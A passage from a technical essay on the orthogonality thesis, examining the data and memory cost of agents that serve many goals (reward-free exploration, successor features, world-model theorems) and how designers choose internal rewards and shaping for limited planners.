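Arbital's example involves the quantum state of the universe, but a simpler version uses a robot that writes text. The robot gets a point if the first k of the 512 bits in its text's SHA512 fingerprint are zeros. It can compute the fingerprint of any text in an instant, so it predicts and scores each option perfectly. But it can't work backwards from a fingerprint to a text, because nobody knows a better method than trying one text after another, which takes 2<sup>k</sup> tries on average. If the robot tests 700,000 texts a second, about as fast as Korf's program examined positions of the cube, it needs an average of 1.5 seconds for 20 zeros,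 18 days for 40 and about 52,000 years for 60.

These goals differ by a single number in the definition of U. Two utility functions can thus be equally short and equally easy to evaluate and install, while one is too hard for any agent that anybody could build. The strong thesis allows this because it compares two agents that pursue the same goal for different reasons, not one agent that pursues two different goals. Goal-specific heuristics don't contradict the thesis either. A robot paid to put the top edges of a cube in place needs the same table as a robot that wants them there for their own sake, and both need the same amount of time to build it.

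However, "the difficulty of the goal" is harder to define than Arbital's line suggests. Bylander's results describe how the work grows over whole families of problems. Judged on its own, any achievable goal counts as easy, because there is a program that stores the solution and produces it immediately, like the robot with the right 20 moves in memory.

Sunehag's framework deals with this by limiting how much information the planner receives. In one example, a program accepts exactly one string of n bits, and the planner tests the possible strings in order. A hint of λ bits gives it the beginning of the string. In the worst case, where the right string comes last in the order, the number of tests is

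$$w(\lambda)=2^{\,n-\min(\lambda,\,n)}$$

With n = 20, the planner needs about a million tests without a hint, 1,024 with a ten-bit hint and one with the whole string as a hint. Sunehag defines the depth of a task as the least work needed when the input can be only slightly longer than the shortest description of an answer. The input usually has no room for the answer itself, because the shortest description may be just a program that searches for it. The formula applies only to this method of search, and another method might need less work.

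Depth also depends on what the planner has stored before the task begins, so a goal can be hard for one robot and easy for another that runs the same program. Giving the two patrolling robots the same M and the same computing time is therefore not enough to test the strong thesis. If the designer gave one robot a table of good patrols and the other an equally large table for some other goal, the first would probably patrol better, regardless of which one was working for tokens.

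## Learning to serve many goals: the cost in data and memory

A designer can give a robot a table of good patrols, but a robot that learns has to build its own from experience. Where it goes and what it remembers depend on whether it is practising for one goal or has to be ready for any goal.

### A stored policy or a stored model

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge begins with agents whose world model, planner and reward are separate parts that a designer can swap. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) lack these separate parts. Instead, a network learns to output actions directly or to estimate how much reward each action will bring. In effect, the planning happens once, during training, and the finished system only looks up the result. This saves a lot of computation, but a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another. Training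 can also discard information that another goal would need, as in the original deep Q-learning systems.

In a larger version of the corridor example, the robot moves through a building with 1,000 rooms, with three possible moves in each room and 20 steps per episode. Moves can have random results, and the probabilities may change from step to step. A complete model then contains 1,000 × 3 × 1,000 × 20 = 60 million probabilities, while a policy for one goal contains only 20,000 moves, one for each room and step. A robot with a model has to work backwards through the 60 million probabilities for each new goal, whereas following a stored policy takes only one lookup per step.

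The model takes up as much memory as 3,000 policies, counting each entry as one number. A designer who knew which 3,000 goals her robot would need might prefer to store the policies, but she would need the model if she couldn't predict the goals.

Millidge places full orthogonality at one end of this trade-off, and thinks humans and deep learning systems both fall short of it. Millidge cares how steep the trade-off is because it may determine whether the future has a few general systems or many specialised ones. The essay derives the trade-off from the no-free-lunch theorem, but that theorem is about planners that see only scores, and it doesn't establish how much more data or memory an agent that can learn a model needs in order to be general. Research on exploration does quantify the extra data needed.

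### Exploring before the reward is known

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, split learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for K episodes of H steps each and sees which states follow its actions, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer interact with the world. It receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1 at each step, which may be chosen to make the task hard, and must return a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. With high probability, the exploration data must be good enough for every such reward function at once. The amount of data needed is measured by the number of episodes, K.

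Jin and colleagues proved that H<sup>5</sup>S²A/ε² episodes are enough, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, and that no method can manage with fewer than H²S²A/ε². (These formulas leave out constants, logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as ε shrinks.) Later algorithms reduced H<sup>5</sup> to H³. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, then proved that H³ is the best possible when transition probabilities can change from step to step. For such worlds the costs are

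$$K_{\text{one known reward}} \approx \frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad K_{\text{any reward}} \approx \frac{S^2 A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

In the building, S is 1,000, A is 3 and H is 20. If the robot is allowed to fall short by 0.2 points out of a possible 20, the formulas give 600 million episodes for one known reward and 600 billion for any reward. The omitted constants could change both numbers considerably, so only the rough ratio of 1,000 to 1 is informative.

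The extra factor of S arises because the robot has to know in detail where a move leads. Suppose one room contains a machine that sends the robot to any of the 1,000 rooms with equal probability, and the robot tries it 10,000 times. If the goal gives a point for landing in one of the first 500 rooms, the robot has to estimate only one probability, and it will typically be off by half a percentage point. But suppose somebody looks at the robot's data before choosing the goal, and rewards exactly those rooms that came up more than ten times. About 420 rooms will qualify, and they make up 54% of the robot's data but only 42% of the true probability, so the robot overrates the machine by 12 percentage points. Reducing this error to half a point would take over 600 times as many tries.

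Jin and colleagues build their lower bound from n machines of this kind. The agent can reach any of them by walking down a branching tree, and each machine leads to 2n final states with nearly equal but unknown probabilities. Learning one machine well enough for every reward function takes about nA/ε² episodes. A reward function can make the agent use a particular machine by placing a point next to it, so the agent has to learn all n, which takes about n²A/ε² episodes. Since n is proportional to S, this gives the S² factor in the bound.

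The exploration algorithm uses temporary rewards in place of the real one. For each room and each step, it assigns one point for being in that room at that step, and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that get there. The building would require 20,000 of these temporary goals. The robot then follows policies picked at random from all those found and counts where each move leads. These counts give an estimated model that any standard planner can use. The algorithm can neglect rooms that are nearly impossible to reach, because a room that even the best policy reaches only once in a million episodes can hardly affect the score for any goal.

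### A list of goals costs much less than every goal

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the extra factor of S "the price of reward generality" and discusses when the extra data is worth collecting. Training a robot from scratch for each of k rewards takes k times as much data as training it for one. Reward-free exploration takes the same amount of data however many rewards follow. Leaving aside factors of H, it becomes the more data-efficient method in the building example after about 1,000 goals.

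Starting from scratch each time is wasteful, however. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that explores without rewards and then has to serve N tasks. For each task, it receives samples of the reward for steps it has already taken. Their algorithm, UCBZero, gives every combination of room, move and step a bonus that shrinks with each visit, and the agent goes wherever it can collect the most bonuses. It needs about

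$$\frac{(\log N + \iota)\,H^5 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where ι is a logarithm that depends on the size of the problem and the permitted chance of failure. The cost therefore contains S instead of S², and N appears only inside a logarithm. In the building, ι is about 44 if the robot may fail 5% of the time. The logarithm of a million is about 14, so preparing for a million goals takes only about a third more exploration than preparing for one. The robot needs to know how many goals it will have to serve, but not which ones.

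Listing the goals in advance greatly reduces the error in the machine with 1,000 exits. Suppose somebody writes down a million goals before the robot collects any data, and each goal rewards a random half of the rooms. After 10,000 tries, the robot's worst estimate for any goal on the list will be off by about 2.5 percentage points. The goal with the 12-point error was chosen by somebody who had seen the data. Without seeing the data, a designer could cover that case only by listing a vast number of goals in advance. For log N alone to reach 1,000, the list would need about 10<sup>434</sup> goals.

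UCBZero also does as well on a single task as the algorithm it is based on, which sees the rewards throughout. Zhang and colleagues find it surprising that pure exploration can learn as fast as exploration guided by a reward. So the guarantee is no worse for this robot if it doesn't know its goal in advance. The robot needs more data once that data has to be good enough for every goal that anybody might name.

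If the agent sees only noisy samples of each reward, no amount of exploration is enough for an unlimited number of tasks, because every new task brings new rewards to estimate. The guarantees for lists are also weaker than they first appear. The bound for Zhang and colleagues' algorithm scales with H<sup>5</sup>, while their lower bound scales with H², which differs by a factor of 8,000 for 20 steps. Ridel and Cohen reduce the main term to SAH³/ε² for lists of moderate length, the same as for one known reward, but their bound has an additional term of S²AH⁴/ε, which is larger unless ε is below 1/(SH), or 1/20,000 in the building example.

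Even so, these results describe the trade-off Millidge asks about, at least for data and for worlds small enough to list state by state. The amount of data needed rises very slowly as the list of goals gets longer, and it never has to exceed S times the amount needed for one goal. One reader who replied to *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that foundation models, which learn from very broad data, have a limited form of orthogonality, because they can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data. If the results for lists of goals also apply to these models, this limited form could need far less data than full orthogonality.

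A factor of S is still prohibitive when there are many states. A hundred lamps that can each be on or off, for example, have about 10<sup>30</sup> states. But learning to serve even a single known goal takes resources proportional to S, which is also infeasible in such a world, so an agent there has to rely on some kind of structure.

### When structure removes the difference

Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, assume that d known features describe every combination of state and action. The reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features, and the agent has to learn the weights for the probabilities. They give an algorithm that prepares for every reward of this kind in about d²H<sup>5</sup>/ε² episodes, and prove that an agent that knows its reward from the start may need d²H²/ε² episodes. Apart from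 factors of H, preparing for all these rewards therefore takes no more episodes in the worst case than preparing for one.

If ten features were enough to describe the building, d² would be 100, compared with 3,000 for one goal (S × A) and 3 million for all goals (S² × A) without features. The number of rooms no longer matters, because learning about one room also teaches the robot something about every room with similar features.

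This result restricts the goals as well as the world. If the features don't distinguish carpeted rooms from uncarpeted ones, no permitted reward can depend on the carpet. The gap between learning for one goal and learning for all goals also disappears partly because learning for one goal has become harder. A designer can describe any building with features by giving each combination of room and move its own feature. But then d is 3,000 and d² is 9 million, which is more than the figure for one goal or for all goals without features. The theorem therefore means that in the hardest worlds with d features, an agent has to explore everything even for a single goal.

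The features also have to be known before exploration begins. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the list of features with a kernel, a rule for how similar two situations are. Someone still has to choose the kernel, but the paper proves comparable guarantees for a broad class of them.

### Preparing answers in advance

Enough data to plan for any goal doesn't save the robot from having to plan. Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues developed, do most of that work before the reward arrives. The designer describes each state s by a list of features φ(s). For a stored policy π, the agent learns the total of each feature that it can expect to meet if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards:

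$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \varphi(s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here γ discounts later steps. If a new reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, the value of the action is the same weighted sum of these totals, w · ψ<sup>π</sup>(s,a), which the agent can compute without simulating anything.

Suppose the corridor robot is in B, discounts by half at each step, and has one feature for each room. It has stored two policies, "go to A and stay there" and "go to C and stay there". Each policy gives it 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 discounted visits to the room it goes to. If a new goal gives 3 points for each step that ends in A and 2 for each step that ends in C, the stored policies are worth 6 and 4, so the robot goes to A.

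For the goal of being in B, both stored policies score zero. But the robot can also consider choosing one move itself before following a stored policy. Staying in B for one step and then leaving scores one point, so it stays. It makes the same comparison at each later step and stays again, so it gets the best possible score using two policies that would both have taken it away from B. If neither policy ever passed through the target room, even after one free move, every option would score zero and the robot would have no basis for choosing between them.

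Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier's forward-backward representations replace the collection of stored policies with a whole family. Each policy in the family has a label z, which is a list of d numbers. Before it sees any reward, the agent learns two functions, F and B, such that

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') = F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)\cdot z$$

where M is the expected number of discounted future visits to s′. When a reward r arrives, the agent computes

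$$z_r = \sum_{s'} r(s')\,B(s')$$

and follows the policy with that label. To see why this works, multiply the expected visits to each state by the reward there and add them up. The value of an action under the policy labelled z<sub>r</sub> is then F(s,a,z<sub>r</sub>) · z<sub>r</sub>. By definition, this policy always takes the action for which that number is highest. A policy that always takes the action with the highest value, as measured by its own later behaviour, is optimal.

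In a discounted version of the building with fixed transition probabilities, the robot could use 50-number labels to find z<sub>r</sub> with at most 50,000 multiplications and then choose each move with 150. The finished agent takes the reward as an input, as orthogonality at run time requires.

The equation for M can hold exactly for every reward if each room has its own dimension, so 1,000 dimensions are always enough for 1,000 rooms. With only 50, the robot compresses the rewards of those rooms into 50 numbers, and many different goals get the same label. Suppose the corridor robot has two dimensions, one for the end rooms and one for the middle. A reward for being in A and a reward for being in C then both get the label (1, 0). The robot behaves the same way for both, so from B it must do badly on at least one. The designer or the training process determines which goals share a label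 when it fixes the dimensions, before anyone specifies a goal.

None of these methods avoids the lower bound of Jin and colleagues, which applies to any agent that must serve every reward using data collected beforehand. They reduce the computation needed for each new goal, but they save data only to the extent that they restrict the goals or exploit structure in the world.

### A model that is right only where it matters

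An agent that has to serve only certain goals can also use a simpler model. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues made this precise with the idea of value equivalence. Let v be a function that assigns a value to each state. For a policy π, a model predicts the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

$$(\mathcal{T}_{\pi} v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

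Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same Bellman update for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets. The models may differ in other ways.

Suppose a machine in the corridor sends the robot to A with probability 1/4, to B with probability 1/2 and to C with probability 1/4. In a simpler model, the machine always sends the robot to B. If A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 2, the true expected value of using the machine is 1, and the simpler model also gives 1, so a robot with these values loses nothing by planning with the simpler model. But if only A is worth a point, the true expected value is 1/4 and the simpler model gives 0, so the robot never uses the machine, even when the machine is its only way to reach A.

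Each additional value function rules out more wrong models. A machine with 1,000 exits has 999 free probabilities, since they have to sum to 1, and each value function fixes one weighted average of them. Determining all the probabilities therefore takes 999 value functions, provided that none is a combination of the others and a constant. A robot that has to be ready for all goals needs the whole distribution for each move, rather than the single average that is enough for one goal. The same difference produced the extra factor of S in the amount of exploration needed.

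Value equivalence also makes Millidge's point about discarded information more precise. A robot with too little memory for a full model can do well with the simple one, because accuracy about anything else would take up memory without improving its score. The missing information becomes a disadvantage only when someone changes the goal.

### What a policy for many goals reveals

Richens and colleagues prove that this way of saving memory stops working once the goals are demanding enough. Their proof covers agents of any internal design that take a goal as an input. An agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1 must achieve a goal at least 72% of the time if the best possible robot would achieve it 80% of the time. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals it has in sequence, such as reaching C, then pressing a button, then returning to A. If a goal offers a choice between several such sequences,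 its depth is the length of the longest one.

They assume a world with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent has at least two actions, sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. If the agent has a failure rate of at most δ on every goal of depth up to n, an observer who sees only its policy can compute an estimate P̂ with

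$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a door opens on 80% of attempts. If a robot has a failure rate of 0.1, meaning that it loses 10% of its achievable chance of success, and its goals go to depth 101, the estimate of the door's probability of opening is within 6 percentage points of the truth. A robot with a failure rate of 0.9 gives the same accuracy if its goals go to depth 901. The bound is much less informative for rare events. If the door opens once in a thousand attempts, the first robot's bound is about half a percentage point, which is nearly five times the true probability, so the robot could perform as well as the theorem requires without having learned that the door ever opens.

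In the proof, the observer gives the robot a choice between two tasks, both of which involve trying the door 50 times. If the robot starts by moving left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it starts by moving right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. Its first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely. When k is small, a perfect robot moves right. The observer raises k by one until the robot switches to moving left, which happens at k = 40 for a door that opens 80% of the time. Dividing 40 by 50 gives the probability. A less competent robot may switch a little too early or too late, so the error bound depends on δ. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole model.

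The values of goals like these depend on the exact probability, so a simplified model would eventually get them wrong. The proof needs only about n such goals for each transition, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal. Value equivalence and the theorem are therefore compatible. A robot can keep a distorted model if it only has to reach a few rooms, but not if people can ask it how often each door opens.

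The theorem has an exception for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Suppose a robot can pull either of two levers to open a door, and its goals all concern whether the door is open immediately afterwards. It only has to know which lever is more likely to work. It chooses the same lever whether the two work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10% of the time, so nobody can work out the probabilities from its policy. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, even a perfect policy for such goals puts no limit on what any transition probability might be.

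In one experiment, researchers recovered models from agents in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and five actions. The models' average error depended mostly on how much the agent had learned. After 500 steps of experience, it was 0.171 with goals of depth 10 and 0.155 with goals of depth 600. After 10,000 steps, the errors at those depths were 0.066 and 0.031. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the method still worked on average. The agents planned with an explicit model that the observer couldn't see. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a model from behaviour, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

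*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to worlds the agent sees only in part. But if every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy may not depend on the true probabilities, and then nobody can recover them from its behavior. According to the paper, the goals in the original proof mostly test whether the agent can tell which of two events is more likely, and don't require it to move around intelligently.

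Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could not work out the goal and the planner together from one policy. The observer in this theorem has an easier task because she chooses the goals and assumes that the agent is fairly good at them. From the agent's success at deep goals, she can also infer the probabilities of the actual world, whereas Savage's postulates let an observer infer only what an agent believes, whether or not it is true. Richens and colleagues add that if the agent is competent only by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model instead.

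They conclude that any general agent has to learn a world model. This supports Millidge's claim that flexibility takes substantial resources, but it doesn't show that a flexible agent needs separate parts. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan or that a designer could replace it with a better model.

An agent that will only ever have one goal can get by with much less data and memory than one that must serve many. Some of Millidge's readers objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and that design is its core. A robot that patrols for its own sake never has to prepare for other jobs, whereas a robot that patrols for tokens may have to, in case its employer changes his mind. The robot with the fixed goal has less to learn, so the difficulty of learning to serve many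 goals doesn't count against the thesis here. The difference is probably smaller for more ambitious goals. A robot that wants to fill the building with paperclips has to find wire, repair machines and deal with locked doors, and each of these is a goal in its own right. If it is good at enough of them, in long enough sequences, its policy contains an accurate model of the building, even though its designer gave it only one final goal.

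## Rewards for limited planners: when the best goal to build in is not the designer's

The robot in the building had one final goal, which was the one its designer wanted it to achieve. But if a robot can't look far ahead, or can't see what it needs to, its designer may get more of what she wants by building in a different goal.

### The best program need not contain the goal

Russell and Subramanian call the best program for a given machine and environment bounded-optimal. If 𝓛 is the set of programs the machine can run and E is its environment, or a range of environments with a probability for each, such a program l\* satisfies

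$$l^* \in \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}} V(l, E)$$

where V is the expected utility, by the designer's U, of the history the program produces. The designer needs U to choose among programs, but the program she chooses need not contain it. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent and add that only some designs represent it explicitly.

Their main example is a mail-sorting machine that must pick a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three address-reading routines, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have average scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after six seconds, the best program just runs the five-second routine. That program doesn't store the value of a correctly sorted letter, because the designer needed U only to work out the scores. If she decides that sending a letter to the wrong town is much worse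 than rejecting it, the scores change and the two-second routine may become the best. She then has to replace the program, since it has no separate U to edit.

### Two rewards

The best of all possible programs is usually very hard to find. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, consider only agents that try to maximise a reward. They distinguish the designer's reward, by which she judges the agent's behaviour, from the internal reward, which the agent is built to maximise. For a given limited agent G, the optimal reward problem is to find

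$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\big[U_D(h) \mid h \sim G(R)\big]$$

Here h is the history that G produces with the internal reward R, U<sub>D</sub> is the designer's score for that history, and 𝓡 is the set of rewards she considers. If 𝓡 includes her own reward, the solution is at least as good for her as building in that reward.

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, compares this with Samuelson and Swinkels's argument about evolution. Many people still fear a snake after hearing that it is harmless. On this view, evolution gave people a general fear of snakes because people aren't good at telling dangerous snakes from harmless ones.

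Sorg, Singh and Lewis compare six types of agent, which differ in their reward and in other settings, such as how far ahead they look and how they represent the world.

| Internal reward | Settings the designer happens to use | Best settings her machine allows | No limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's own | Conventional agent | Best limited agent with her reward | Best possible agent with her reward |
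| The best for that agent | Reward tuned to fixed settings | Reward and settings tuned together | Best possible agent with any reward |

They conjecture that in many environments, tuning the reward and settings together beats tuning the settings alone. Without limits on the agent, a different internal reward gives no advantage, because an agent that can follow any rule from histories to actions already does as well as possible by the designer's reward. (The paper names a different pair of agents here, but its reasoning concerns the two unlimited ones, as does the version in Sorg's dissertation.) Because finding the best settings is usually intractable, the experiments compare agents with fixed settings.

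### A bird looking for worms

In the first experiment, a simulated bird lives in a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor until the bird eats it, and then a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is one point per worm. The bird sees the whole grid, learns a model of what its actions do and plans d steps ahead. If several actions look equally good, it picks one at random. Reaching the next worm can require planning 8 steps ahead, so a bird with a smaller d may find no reward in any direction and move at random.

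The internal reward adds a bonus for doing things the bird hasn't done recently:

$$R_I = \beta_E\,[\text{has just eaten}] + \beta_c\Big(1-\frac{1}{c}\Big)$$

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action after one step earns no bonus, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9β<sub>c</sub>. This makes the bird search systematically when it can't see a way to a worm.

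Sorg and colleagues tuned the two weights separately for each depth from 0 to 9, then measured performance over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so it behaves randomly with either reward. From depth 8 on, it forages optimally with the designer's reward, so no other reward can improve on that. At depths 1 to 7, the internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as looking two steps further ahead with the designer's reward.

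The second experiment removes the limit on planning depth and restricts what the bird sees. The bird now notices a worm only when both are on the same square, but it still plans as if it could see the complete state of the world.

| Agent | Mean reward per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
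| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird that wants only worms does far worse than a bird that acts at random. Sorg explains that it tends to get stuck exploring the same location repeatedly. Suppose it finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor. Its model then predicts that going there can turn up a worm. The next worm is in another corridor and will stay there until the bird eats it, so every return visit fails. Each failure lowers the predicted chance, but never to zero. Meanwhile, the model predicts that an action the bird has never tried will change nothing, so the bird sees no reason to explore elsewhere, whereas a random bird eventually finds the worm by chance.

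The best internal reward gives eating a weight of 0.147 and the bonus for doing something different a weight of 0.989. The designer cares only about worms, but a bird with this reward eats far more of them than one rewarded only for eating. The unbounded agent does better still because it keeps track of where it has looked since its last meal.

Two more experiments put the bird in worlds that its model can't represent correctly. In one, a dark room covers two squares that the bird can't tell apart. With the designer's reward, it keeps entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. In the other world, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, and the bird tries to push through even though walking around would be quicker. In these experiments, the internal reward penalises moves that the bird's model has recently predicted badly and adds a small bonus for actions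 it has rarely tried. With this reward, performance rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895 in the dark-room world, where the best agent that avoids the obstacle scored 0.0903. In the windy world it rose from 0.0335 to 0.0806, compared with 0.0826 for the best agent that avoids the obstacle.

The reward tuned for each world also worked well in the other. This is limited evidence, from one kind of agent in two similar worlds, that the same reward can compensate for an agent's flaw in more than one environment. The penalty depends on the bird's own prediction errors, so a designer whose goal is about worms may do best by giving the bird a goal that is partly about the bird itself.

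Sorg's dissertation adds an experiment in which the best internal reward reverses the designer's preferences. An agent can eat worms where it finds them or carry them to a pond and use them to catch fish. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. The agent needs about 12,000 steps of trial and error to learn to fish. If it lives for 12,000 to 25,000 steps, it could learn to fish but wouldn't have enough time left to benefit. The best internal reward for such a life makes worms very attractive and fish very unattractive. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward penalises eating worms, so that the agent doesn't eat its bait on the way to the pond. With a reward that keeps the designer's ranking, the agent can't benefit from fishing until its life lasts about 40,000 steps.

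### A reward that leaves the best policy alone

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a kind of extra reward that can guide an agent without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential φ, a number for each state that expresses how promising it is. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives an additional

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\varphi(s')-\varphi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. As Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, restate the result, this potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of every MDP. Over H steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

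$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^H\varphi(s_H)-\varphi(s_0)$$

All plans start in the same state, so φ(s<sub>0</sub>) doesn't affect their ranking. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the other term approaches zero as H grows.

The corridor robot again starts in A, gets a point for each step that ends in C and discounts by half. If it looks only one step ahead, every move from A scores 0. Suppose the designer sets each room's potential to the value of the best plan from that room, which is 1 for A and 2 for B and C. Moving from A to B now scores 0 + ½ × 2 − 1 = 0, and staying in A scores 0 + ½ × 1 − 1 = −½. In every room the best moves score 0 and all others score less, so the robot acts perfectly by looking one step ahead. But the designer had to solve the problem herself to find this potential. A rougher potential may still help, but less reliably.

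Chess programs similarly look some moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) proves that adding such an estimate at the end of a plan is equivalent to potential-based shaping, so shaping is a search heuristic in the form of a reward. Other internal rewards can do more, because they can favour one of two paths that begin and end in the same states, whereas shaping adds the same total to both.

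This extra freedom doesn't help a planner whose only flaw is that it stops looking ahead too soon, because a perfect estimate of what comes afterwards fully corrects that flaw. But it can help planners that make errors within the steps they look ahead. Sorg and colleagues tested a planner that sampled two possible results of each action, in 5 × 5 mazes with eight pits and moves that went wrong 20% of the time. With a tuned general reward, it came close to optimal behaviour at every depth they tested, and did better than with tuned shaping. In the board game Othello, Sorg found a similar advantage when another sampling planner looked 16 moves ahead, but no significant difference between the best versions at 32.

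### Is the internal reward a heuristic or a goal?

One might object that the bird still has the designer's goal, and that its bonus is only a heuristic to make up for poor planning. We can test this by improving the planner without changing the internal reward. The bonus should then affect the bird's behavior less if it is only a heuristic, and at least as much as before if it is part of the bird's goal.

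Suppose the designer of the corridor robot adds a bonus of 4 points for every move from A to B instead of using a potential. The table gives the robot's expected total discounted reward from A, by the designer's own standard.

| Internal reward | Looks 1 step ahead | Looks 2 or more steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 1/2 | 1 |
| Designer's reward plus the bonus | 1 | 0 |
| Designer's reward plus shaping | 1 | 1 |

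With the designer's reward alone, the one-step robot chooses at random in A until it happens to reach B. With the bonus, it goes straight to B, then to C, where it stays. But if it looks two steps ahead from B, going to C and staying there scores 1 + ½ = 1.5, while returning to A and coming back scores 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. So it moves back and forth between A and B and never enters C. Looking further ahead doesn't change this.

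Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered a similar problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving toward the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles.

By this test, shaping is a heuristic and the 4-point bonus is part of the goal. The first experiment with the bird doesn't settle whether its bonus is a heuristic or part of its goal, because Sorg and colleagues chose new weights at each depth. A good enough estimate of what lay beyond the bird's lookahead could have had the same effect without changing its goal.

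In the second experiment, by contrast, the bird's planning depth was already unlimited. Its model was an MDP, though the wrong one, so shaping based on what the bird could see would not have changed its best plans within that model. Shaping could only have affected how it chose between equally good plans, and any other change in this planner's behavior would have required a change of goal.

Suppose the designer gives that bird a memory of where it has looked but keeps the same weights. The bird gains about 0.40 by choosing an action it last took ten steps ago over one it took two steps ago, which is nearly three times the value of eating a worm. If it planned well for this reward, it would probably spend much of its time on neglected actions, including walking into walls, even when it could work out where the worm was. Nobody ran this test, but the fishing experiment is similar. With the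 reward tuned for a life of 25,000 steps, the agent kept eating worms when it lived longer. With the reward tuned for 26,000 steps, it learned to fish and soon collected more of what the designer valued.

The designer can therefore choose the reward freely, but the best choice depends on the planner. If she improves the planner, she may have to change the reward as well.

Sorg describes an extreme case in which the reward alone determines what the agent does. For any policy π, the agent gets 0 when it takes the action π prescribes and −1 otherwise. It will then follow π whatever its model predicts, whether it looks one step ahead or a million. This reward makes planning unnecessary, but it also means the agent gains nothing when its planning improves. With a reward for reaching a certain room, the agent can benefit from better planning, but its own mistakes can keep it from getting there.

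### When looking less far ahead works better

A planner with a poor model may do better if it ignores the distant future. Suppose the robot can take one point now or go through ten doors to a prize worth 5 points. It gets one try at each door, and each door opens 80% of the time, so the route is worth 5 × 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.54 points. If the robot believes that each door opens 90% of the time, it values the route at 1.74 points and gives up the certain point. A robot that looks only five steps ahead doesn't see the prize, so it takes the point and does better.

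This works only because the model is wrong. If each door really opened 90% of the time, the short-sighted robot would lose 0.74 points on average. In 2015, Nan Jiang and colleagues concluded that a planner with an inaccurate model can do better with a shorter horizon than the one its designer uses to judge it. In the maze experiment, where sampling caused the errors, a planner that used exact values as its estimates did better looking one step ahead than looking three steps ahead.

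When a utility function is a discounted sum of rewards, giving later rewards less weight changes the agent's goal as well as its search. The birds discounted rewards by 1% per step, although their designer judged them by their long-run average. Sorg calls this another instance of designing the agent's goal. Like the novelty bonus, a short horizon that helps now could hurt the agent once it has a better model.

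### Bonuses for what the agent has learned

Ordinary shaping depends on the state of the world, but many useful bonuses depend on what the agent has already seen or done. Lidayan and colleagues extend the method to these bonuses by treating the agent's whole history as part of its state. They divide the value of such a state into the value of the agent's information and the value its physical position would have if the agent had learned nothing. A television that changes channels at random adds nothing to the value of the agent's information, but a bonus for surprise can keep the agent watching it, as the coin-flipping machine kept the knowledge-seeking robot occupied.

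They use potentials on the history h, so that the bonus at step t is

$$F(h_t)=\gamma\,\varphi(h_t)-\varphi(h_{t-1})$$

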